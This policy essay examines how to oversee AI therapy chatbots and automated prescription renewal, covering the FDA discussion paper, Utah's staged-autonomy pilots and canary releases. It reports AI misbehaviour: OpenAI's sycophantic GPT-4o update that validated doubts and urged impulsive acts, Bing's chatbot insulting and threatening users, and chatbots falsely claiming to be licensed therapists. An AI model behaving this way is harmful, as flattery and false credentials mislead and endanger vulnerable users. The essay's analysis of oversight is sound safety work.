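On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that contains 26 questions for the public and has no legal force. Formal rules could take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

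The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) includes two of the agency's examples: suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive.

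These axes suit a single piece of advice better than they suit therapy. A clinician might accept each of a chatbot's replies, yet together the replies can leave the user more dependent on the chatbot than on their friends. The FDA would assess whole conversations for drift towards riskier advice, which helps, but dependence may take months and many conversations to develop. The axes also leave out the number of users, so an error gets the same rating whether 200 people could encounter it or 200 million.

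Testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running the finished product through standard tests without patients. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, stays within its role under emotional pressure, and admits uncertainty. A device that sent everyone to hospital would also fail. The graders, including any AI grader, would have to be independent of the device maker and the developer of the underlying model.

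Clinical confirmation would follow, for which the FDA describes five methods: tests on old patient records, running the device silently alongside real care, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which may be randomised. It suggests that some devices would not need a prospective study, but for a therapy chatbot the other four methods seem insufficient. Conversations with actors can show whether the chatbot notices a hint about suicide, but not whether it makes depression better or worse, because the actors don't have depression.

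After release, makers might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency's paper doesn't explain how makers should set the performance targets for all this testing, and argues that the agency should have dealt with that first.

Most therapy chatbots depend on another company's model. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on how they built a model, where it fails on health questions, and how they will announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file, much as a drug company can refer to a capsule supplier's confidential recipe, but would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The FDA asks what would persuade developers to take part, since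 they have little reason to disclose this information to help a small customer.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, wants them to have less to prove before launch and makes a reasonable case for relying more on monitoring after launch. A trial tests one version of the software on one group of people, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers the version people are using now and can catch failures nobody predicted.

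Abrams told the advisory committee that the FDA already approves products too often and evaluates their problems later. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could supervise devices that change constantly. Lenz writes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but she is sceptical because, in her experience, the device centre has been reluctant to use that option.

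Whether the exchange is safe depends on what monitoring can detect. Clinicians reading a sample of conversations would soon notice if an update had made a chatbot worse at recognising suicidal plans. The maker would find it much harder to detect a small rise in suicide attempts, because it would need a reliable background rate and a record of nearly every attempt.

The exchange therefore makes sense for faults that reviewers can see in the conversations. For slow or common harms, the maker would also need a randomised comparison after release, which the paper's monitoring options do not include.

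The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the agency to refine them and keep the framework from covering software that is not legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that a telehealth trade group asked for manufacturers to be accountable and for joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies can try products under relaxed rules. Utah already has a sandbox, which it has used to let AI renew some prescriptions.

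Healthcare providers mainly want developers to be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily had told the advisory committee that liability usually falls on whoever deploys a system, so providers have good reason to raise the issue.

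In 2025, the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies preferred the existing rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of AI companions and other chatbots, whether or not their makers market them for health.

### Predetermined change control plans

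A device maker normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes and the tests each must pass in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve them.

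Suppose a chatbot has a separate program that looks for signs of crisis. The maker's plan might allow retraining that program every three months if the new version misses no more than 20 of 1,000 test messages that clinicians have judged urgent. If it misses more, the old version stays in place. This limit is a gate, so having no test result would also block the update.

Such a plan works because the maker knows what it will change. A plan for a new language model is much harder to write, because the model may alter the chatbot's tone, memory, knowledge and willingness to disagree all at once. The maker may not choose when the model changes, either. When OpenAI withdrew the model behind the Woebot trial in January 2024, any company still relying on it had to switch or stop. A contract can require notice and keep an old version available for a while, but a small company has limited power to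 insist on these terms.

Small declines can also add up over frequent updates. If the rule allows each new version to score up to one percentage point below the last, the chatbot could be ten points worse after ten updates, even though every update complied with the plan. The FDA suggests repeating the tests that the device passed before sale, which would prevent this if the maker had to meet the original thresholds each time. Repeating the tests would not help with anything they failed to measure, and after many updates the maker may also have tuned its product to them.

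A plan also cannot change a device's intended use. A maker could use one to improve a prescription chatbot for adults with depression, but would need a new application to sell it without a prescription or offer it to teenagers. The FDA therefore keeps control over the expansions that most worried its advisers, while the maker handles routine updates. But a new model, which the maker may regard as a routine update, can change the product more than a new group of users would.

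### Provisional access in Germany, Britain and the United States

Germany has the most experience with letting makers collect evidence while patients use their apps. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists there have been able to prescribe listed health apps, many of them for mental health, and public insurers must pay for them. An app must have the European safety mark for medical devices before its maker can apply for a listing. If the maker has already shown a benefit, the federal drugs and devices agency can list the app permanently. If not, the maker can submit early data and a study plan to gain a provisional listing of up to 12 months, which the agency can extend by another 12.

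By the end of 2024 the agency had listed just under 70 apps, but only about a dozen had proved their benefit at the outset. Of the rest, between 20 and 30 had since won a permanent listing, about nine had left the directory, and the others were still gathering evidence. Roughly three in four of those that had reached an outcome were therefore confirmed. Some apps left for commercial reasons, but others failed their trials. M-sense, a migraine app, left the directory in 2022 after a trial did not show the expected benefit. Insurers had by then been paying for it for more than a year.

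Two features of the German scheme limit its risk. An app must meet the safety requirements for devices before any patient gets it, so only the evidence of benefit is postponed. The maker must also complete a comparative study by a deadline or lose the listing. If the FDA accepted more uncertainty without a similar deadline, a device could remain on sale indefinitely with the main questions about it unanswered.

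Germany's record provides little evidence about chatbots because most of the listed apps follow fixed programmes. If a chatbot's model changed three times during a 12-month study, the trial would test several different products.

Two British schemes limit participation more tightly, and neither gives an open-ended chatbot directly to the public. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety while their makers gathered more evidence. Patients use them after an assessment, with support from a trained practitioner. The device regulator runs AI Airlock, a programme begun in 2024 in which companies and officials test how to regulate AI devices.

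The FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, comes closer to doing so. Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, reports that participating devices are exempt from certain pre-sale requirements while their makers collect data through Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The glucose sensor maker Dexcom was the first to join, in July 2026. Another participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot therefore allows an AI therapist to treat patients with the FDA's agreement, although the agency has never authorised one.

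There is a good argument for testing Limbic this way. Medicare can identify its patients and pays for their hospital care, so investigators could link use of the therapy to later admissions, which nobody can easily do for ChatGPT. But older people may react differently from 20-year-olds, and without a randomised comparison group, the records would leave doubt about whether the therapy caused any difference in admissions. The FDA could make the pilot much more informative by requiring such a group and announcing in advance which results would end a product's exemption.

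### Chatbots with no medical purpose

These rules do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot if its maker claims no medical purpose and the FDA does not infer one. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the 2025 committee, began the meeting by excluding widely available AI tools from the discussion. If a person typed the same message about feeling hopeless into a prescription device, a wellness app and ChatGPT, all three could give the same reply, but only the prescription device would need the FDA's authorisation.

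The boundary is unclear even for purpose-built products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that Ash was a wellness product and that existing rules were adequate for such low-risk products. He said the company repeatedly tells users that Ash cannot diagnose and that they should use it alongside professional care. Yet he and his colleagues ran a ten-week study of people with at least moderate depression or anxiety, and measured whether their symptoms improved. Zuckerman's objection to the category seems right for such users, who can move from a mild problem to a crisis while using the same app.

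Companies also have a financial reason to avoid medical claims. Pear Therapeutics, which made reSET, went bankrupt in 2023 after struggling to persuade insurers to pay. Woebot's maker closed its app in 2025, and its founder cited the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Former users of both companies' products could still use ChatGPT. The current rules therefore put the heaviest burden on companies willing to test a treatment, even though a company that makes no medical claims can reach far more people who are ill.

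The main argument for regulating by actual use is that risk comes from what people do with a product, whatever its label says. Large developers cannot plausibly claim ignorance of that use. OpenAI, for example, publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The law may allow this approach, since the FDA can consider a product's design and distribution when it decides what the maker intends. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. In those cases, the agency would have little need to infer the maker's intent.

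People use general-purpose chatbots for almost everything. If use alone made a chatbot a medical device, it would count as a treatment for depression, a diabetes adviser and a pregnancy guide, and its maker might need trials for each use before releasing an update. Regulators would also need to know what people discuss in private conversations, and someone would have to decide whether complaining about a bad day at work counts as therapy. Search engines and online forums could meet the same test.

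Makers might respond by having their chatbots refuse to talk about mental health, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask. Worse, if a regulator treated good crisis responses as proof of medical intent, the safest legal course would be to stop improving them. Authorisation could also protect companies. Abrams warned that FDA approval could shield a company, making it harder for people it had harmed to seek compensation.

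These objections are strong against requiring full authorisation for every general-purpose chatbot, but weaker against narrower duties. Without declaring a chatbot a treatment, a law could require any company whose chatbot has many users to have its responses to suicidal, manic and psychotic users independently tested before each major release, and to report serious harms afterwards. The law should consider how many people use the chatbot for emotional support, rather than their share of all users. If only 2 per cent of 800 million users did so, that would still be 16 million people, far more than any purpose-built chatbot is likely to have.

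States have begun to act without waiting for the FDA. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional in 2025, and California's companion chatbot law applies partly based on a system's ability to meet users' social needs, even if its developer makes no health claims. But the Illinois ban also depends largely on whether a company offers therapy, so people in Illinois can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about depression. If the developer changes that chatbot, no device regulator checks the new version before release, and any review it must pass is the developer's own.

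## Removing human review in stages: Utah's psychiatric refill pilot

Utah has used its sandbox to set up a rollout that gives an AI more autonomy in stages, regardless of the number of users. In March 2026 the state signed an agreement allowing Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, to use its AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. At first a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, physicians will review renewals only after the AI has sent them, and eventually they will check just a sample. This design could be called staged autonomy, because physicians review less as evidence builds up.

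Legion has not started the pilot, so it has not passed any gate. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as of 2 December, the company planned to launch by the end of the year. The only results so far come from Doctronic, whose AI began handling a much wider range of renewals in Utah in January 2026.

### The terms of the agreement

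The pilot is for Utah patients who are stable on a drug a doctor has already prescribed and who want the same dose. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists 13 eligible drugs, mostly antidepressants such as fluoxetine and sertraline. The AI cannot start a patient on a drug, switch drugs or change a dose. It also cannot renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, or anything that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring.

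These exclusions rule out the main drugs for bipolar disorder and psychosis, but not everyone who has those illnesses. Someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder may be taking an antidepressant alone, which can trigger mania. The agreement therefore lists events that require the AI to pass the case to a clinician, including signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm or mania, a change in pregnancy status, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, and a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists can also refer cases.

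Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If only the hours when a clinic is open count, that could be three working days, so a patient who mentioned suicide on a Friday evening might wait until Wednesday. That would be far too slow unless the chatbot also directed the patient to immediate help.

Legion must report to the state every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. The agreement lasts 12 months. If that term began at signing, as Doctronic's did, it will end about three months after the planned launch unless the state extends it.

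The state has given up some of its power to penalise Legion for letting software authorise renewals, but harmed patients can still sue. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription must carry a licensed physician's name, and the company must either have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. It also cannot use its terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

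### What the two gates can show

Legion must pass two stages of physician review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the agreement. Physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99 per cent, which allows at most nine disagreements. Monthly random sampling follows.

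Suppose physicians would disagree with the AI on a proportion p of all requests in the long run. If the cases are independent, the chance of passing the first gate is the chance of seeing four or fewer disagreements in 250:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 requests are disagreements. The second gate works the same way, with 1,000 requests and up to nine disagreements.

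| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none | Almost none |

The first gate is fairly weak. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent falls short of the 98 per cent standard but would still pass about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the stricter second gate, but by then the AI would have sent pharmacies about 30 renewals that a physician would have questioned. At that stage, a reviewer can no longer stop a prescription and can only ring the patient afterwards.

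The first gate would be easier still to pass if a company could retry. With five separate attempts, each on 250 new requests, a system at 3 per cent would have an even chance of passing at least once. The AI office states that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", but does not say how many times a company may try again.

If physicians found no serious harm in any of the 1,250 cases, the rule of three would show only that the rate of serious harm is probably below about 1 in 400, which allows up to 240 cases in 100,000 renewals. This limit is optimistic, because a physician who reviews a request doesn't see what happens to the patient over the following month.

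### Agreement and safety

The gates measure how often a physician agrees with the AI, so a dangerous system could score well if dangerous cases are rare. Suppose one request in 100 comes from a patient who should not get the renewal. If a program approved every request, a perfect reviewer would disagree with it 1 per cent of the time. The program would have an 89 per cent chance of passing the first gate and a 41 per cent chance of passing both, but it would catch none of the patients who should not get a renewal.

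The physician may also rely on the information the AI collected. If the chatbot asks about mood but not about sleep, both the AI and the physician could mistake early mania for a treatment that is working, and the case would count as an agreement.

Some disagreements between the AI and its reviewers matter little. If the AI sends a healthy patient to a doctor, the patient loses some time, but if it renews an antidepressant during mania, it may cause serious harm. A single agreement rate can give both errors the same weight. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers also score each disagreement for risk, which is sensible.

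Utah's newer agreements address the problem of rare cases more directly. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review. In pilots where the AI diagnoses and treats conditions such as mild acne, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company needs only 95 per cent agreement, but the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition that requires it to hand over the case.

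Zero missed hard stops is the better test for vulnerable patients, provided that enough patients have a hard stop. If only 10 of the first few hundred did and the AI caught all 10, it could still be missing up to a quarter of such cases. Legion could avoid waiting for these rare patients by having trained actors play people with early mania or hidden suicidal thoughts, and requiring the AI to refer nearly all of them.

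### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's pilot is broader than Legion's, and its original gates were looser.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, including blood thinners, birth control and antidepressants | Psychiatric maintenance drugs only |
| Reviewed before sending | 250 patients at first, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests |
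| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Required agreement | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Later checks | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) names agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, so officials had to judge whether Doctronic had done well enough. Counting each medication group separately was an important improvement, because under the first version 250 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for antidepressants as well. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

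After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who judged 31 per cent of those referrals overcautious.

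Doctronic would fail Legion's first gate at either agreement rate. Out of 250 recommendations, there would be about 22 disagreements at 91 per cent and seven or eight at 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is also generous, since it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. Legion may do better because its list excludes drugs that need laboratory tests.

The results rest on a small sample and on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that most disagreements carried mild risk.

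If two careful physicians disagree about more than 2 per cent of refills, an AI as good as either of them would usually fail Legion's gates. A score above 98 per cent might then mean that Legion's cases are unusually easy, or that reviewers have started approving whatever the AI recommends. The state could tell these apart by asking some reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer.

Doctronic was still in its first stage in August, seven months after launch, and does not appear to have announced a move to the second stage since. Its first term ended in October 2026, and the AI office had said that any extension would need a new decision. The slow progress is mildly reassuring because it suggests that officials are not advancing the pilot on a timetable. But Utah approved its October pilots before either refill company was known to have passed a gate, so the state's overall programme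 is expanding faster than evidence about it is accumulating.

### Objections from doctors, and the case for access

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about Doctronic's pilot only after it had begun, and in April asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a refill is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and assesses whether the treatment still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that assessment may spend years on the wrong drug. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told reporters that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

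The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that a physician was still approving every refill and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. The physician's approval is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it has little bearing on whether to begin the second. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

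In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to the whole approach. He argues that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, then deploy first and promise to study performance later. He would prefer something like medical licensing, where an AI must meet national standards before it treats anyone and is supervised afterwards. He argues that passing a written exam would not be enough, because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or tell patients what they want to hear. He also points out that FDA guidance would make Doctronic's system a medical device.

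The AI office replies that a company may propose benchmarks but that officials, advised by clinicians, must approve them. Bressman has the stronger case on Doctronic. The company's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which tested diagnosis and treatment plans but not refills. Legion's agreement sets pass marks in advance, which addresses part of his criticism. The first stage of each pilot also resembles the supervised test he wants, since a physician can stop a bad renewal. His objection is much stronger against the second stage, which Legion could enter after only 250 requests.

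Michelle Mello of Stanford also warns that once people have accepted a system, its maker may change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes this as scope creep. Doctronic's co-founder has already talked about tuning the AI to approve more renewals. If the company does that after passing a gate, the agreement rate that got it through will have been measured on the earlier version.

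Utah argues that these risks are justified because most of its counties have too few mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. A patient who cannot get a timely refill may run out of an antidepressant, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. Automated renewals could prevent some of these gaps and give clinicians more time for complicated patients.

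The pilot benefits fewer people than the shortage affects. Everyone eligible already has a prescription and is doing well on it, so the pilot helps people without any care only if clinicians use the time they save to see them. The first stage saves little time because physicians review every request. The monthly reports also don't compare participants with similar patients outside the pilot, and the state would need that comparison to show that fewer people ran out of medicine.

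### Staged autonomy for conversations

Removing human review in stages suits refills because each one is a single decision that can usually wait a few hours for a physician. A therapy chatbot makes a decision with every reply, and users expect replies within seconds. At the average rate in the Ash pilot, 250 users would send about 20,000 messages a week, too many for physicians to approve each reply.

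A maker could instead require human review only for the most important decisions, and remove it in stages. At first, a clinician might approve each new exercise plan, or join any conversation in which the chatbot detects a possible crisis, and step back only after the chatbot has handled enough of those cases well. Ordinary replies would still go out unchecked, so this would offer little protection against dependence on the chatbot.

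## Canary releases in software

Clinicians cannot approve every reply that a popular chatbot sends, but its maker can put each new version through a canary release. This method is very good at catching crashes and slow pages, but its assumptions fit a server crash much better than a chatbot encouraging a person's delusion.

### How a canary release works

A canary release usually starts inside the company, where employees use the new version for their own work and find the obvious faults. Engineers then give it to a small random share of users, the canary group, while the rest stay on the old version as a control group. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a new version that fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5 per cent of traffic, instead of releasing it to everyone at once, reduces the failures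 from 20 per cent of all requests to 1 per cent.

Engineers have to count errors separately for each version because an overall error rate of 1 per cent is easy to overlook. They also compare the users of each version over the same hours. Comparing this week's users with last week's is riskier because people use a service differently at weekends, and the difference can look like a fault in the new version.

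Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, favoring those that most closely track problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anyone and so cause false alarms. Engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary.

If the canary group looks healthy, engineers widen the release, perhaps from 1 per cent to 5, then 25, then everyone. Google suggests relying on crashes and failed requests in the smallest stage, because they are clear even with little data, and adding subtler metrics as the group grows. A company that follows Google's advice to run one canary at a time can't release a new version every day and watch each one for a week. The release schedule therefore limits how slowly a harm can develop and still be detected, unless the company keeps some users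 on an old version for much longer, in a holdback.

If the canary group does much worse than the control group, software can pause the release and roll it back without waiting for a manager. The rollback is quick because the old version is still running.

Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that releases have caused so many failures at Google that the company now assumes any new release may contain bugs. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice.

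### The CrowdStrike failure

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file crashed the computers, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million systems crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the United Kingdom, an IT system used by more than half of GP practices went down, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

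CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but it sent this kind of file to everyone at once. An automatic check should have rejected the file, but a bug in the check let it through. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the fault would have been obvious within minutes. A few hours' delay would have done little harm, since the file was for collecting data.

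A computer that crashes on startup can't send an error report, so a stopping rule that counted error reports might never have triggered. A gate that required the canary machines to stay online would have held the release.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already received it, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). CrowdStrike promised in its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024) to start future updates with a canary on a small subset of systems and then widen them in stages. It had added the extra stages and checks by 6 August, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

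### Four assumptions

A canary release protects users well if a harm appears quickly, shows up in the metrics the company collects, can be undone, and affects only the users who were exposed. A server crash mostly meets these conditions. The server stops responding within seconds, and failed requests are among the first things engineers measure. Engineers can usually restart the server with the old version, and customers on other servers are unaffected. CrowdStrike's case was unusually bad because the company could not undo the damage remotely.

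For slow systems, such as those that encode video, Google's handbook recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work. A web page loads in a second or two, so an hour-long canary covers thousands of page loads. But if a new version of a chatbot starts agreeing with a woman who believes that her employer is sending her coded messages, her belief may take weeks to harden, and she may not lose her job for months. A canary lasting an hour, or even a week, would end too early to detect either harm.

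A user whose illness is getting worse can look like a satisfied customer in the company's data. She may open the app more often, write longer messages and give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with her. A server crash can only worsen a new version's ratings and usage, but her worsening illness improves them, which makes a wider release more likely if the company judges the version by those measures.

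Rolling back the chatbot changes its next reply, but it doesn't undo her new beliefs or get her job back. It may not fully restore the chatbot's earlier behavior either, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If she continues the same conversation, the old version will be responding to weeks of messages in which the new one agreed with her. A memory feature could bring the same material into new conversations. A proper rollback would also have to deal with saved conversations and memories.

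The assumption that one user's exposure does not affect others is more plausible. A user's delusion is unlikely to spread to many people in the control group, though it may harm her family, on whom the company has no data. Google warns that a reply from the canary can change what a user sends next, which may then go to the control version. Keeping each account on one version reduces this problem, but someone with separate work and personal accounts may still use both versions.

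Comparing a new version with the current one misses any fault they share, so Google recommends using absolute standards as well. A chatbot maker could set a maximum rate at which any version may endorse a delusion in testing, regardless of the previous version's rate.

Canary releases are named after the canaries that miners used to detect gas, because the birds succumb to it before people do. A random 1 per cent of users is no more sensitive than the rest. To get the same early warning from real people, a company would have to expose the most vulnerable users first, which would be indefensible. Before the canary release begins, it can instead test the system with simulated vulnerable users, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did in their audit.

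### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of ChatGPT users, who liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

Late in training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes intended to improve the model's use of memory and to include more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,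 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Results from its offline tests, which use prepared prompts and no live users, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. It used tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block a release.

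OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user comparisons overrule the human testers. That seems right, but the user comparison was also flawed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that test whether or not its answers were good for people. An AI developer can avoid this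 by basing release decisions on at least one metric that was not used in training.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. A full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours.

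According to OpenAI, the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that rate also applied then, the figure would have been about 350,000 people in an ordinary week. Many of them would have used the flattering version for several days. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people it harmed.

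If OpenAI had paused at 5 per cent over that weekend, about 25 million people would have had the update instead of 500 million, still far more than enough to produce the complaints that alerted the company. But the pause would have helped only if staff had read what users were writing, because the ratings from the earlier test had been favourable.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback. The public evidence for them is uneven:

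| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept. OpenAI included such tests in its safety report on GPT-5 in August 2025. |
| Let problems such as deception or personality block a launch | Kept at least once, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. |
| Improve comparisons between groups of users | Partly visible. OpenAI now measures sycophancy in real use, but has not published the design of its comparisons. |
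| Announce model updates and explain their known limitations | Partly kept. OpenAI publishes notes on updates, in varying detail. |
| Add an optional "alpha" stage for volunteers in some cases | OpenAI does not appear to have announced a regular one. |
| Give hands-on testers more weight | Outsiders cannot check. |

The sycophancy tests seem to have helped. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies were roughly 70 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Yet the same August version of GPT-5 did badly on OpenAI's tests of difficult mental health conversations, so testing for sycophancy had not prevented other failures.

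### Microsoft's Bing preview

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft introduced a chatbot built on an OpenAI model in its Bing search engine and gradually let people in from a waiting list. Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which it argued with them, insulted them or made threats. In one that lasted about two hours, it told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

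After a week, Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or prompt replies that did not fit the intended tone. On 17 February, the company limited people to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It began to relax the limits a few days later.

Bing's failures were at least as strange as GPT-4o's, but far fewer people encountered them because Microsoft had restricted access. Microsoft also had a less drastic remedy than rollback. The problems came mainly from long conversations, so it could limit their length. Shorter conversations would not have fixed OpenAI's update, which flattered people from the first reply.

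People exposed the fault during the preview by describing what the chatbot had written. In the same week, Microsoft's ratings showed a thumbs-up for 71 per cent of the answers that people rated. Many early testers were journalists and enthusiasts who deliberately pushed the chatbot to misbehave, which made them good at finding failures. Their testing revealed less about how those replies would affect a lonely teenager, and two weeks was too short to find out.

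### What a one per cent canary can measure

A 1 per cent canary of 800 million weekly users contains 8 million people. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15 per cent, the number who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week is:

800,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0015 = 12,000

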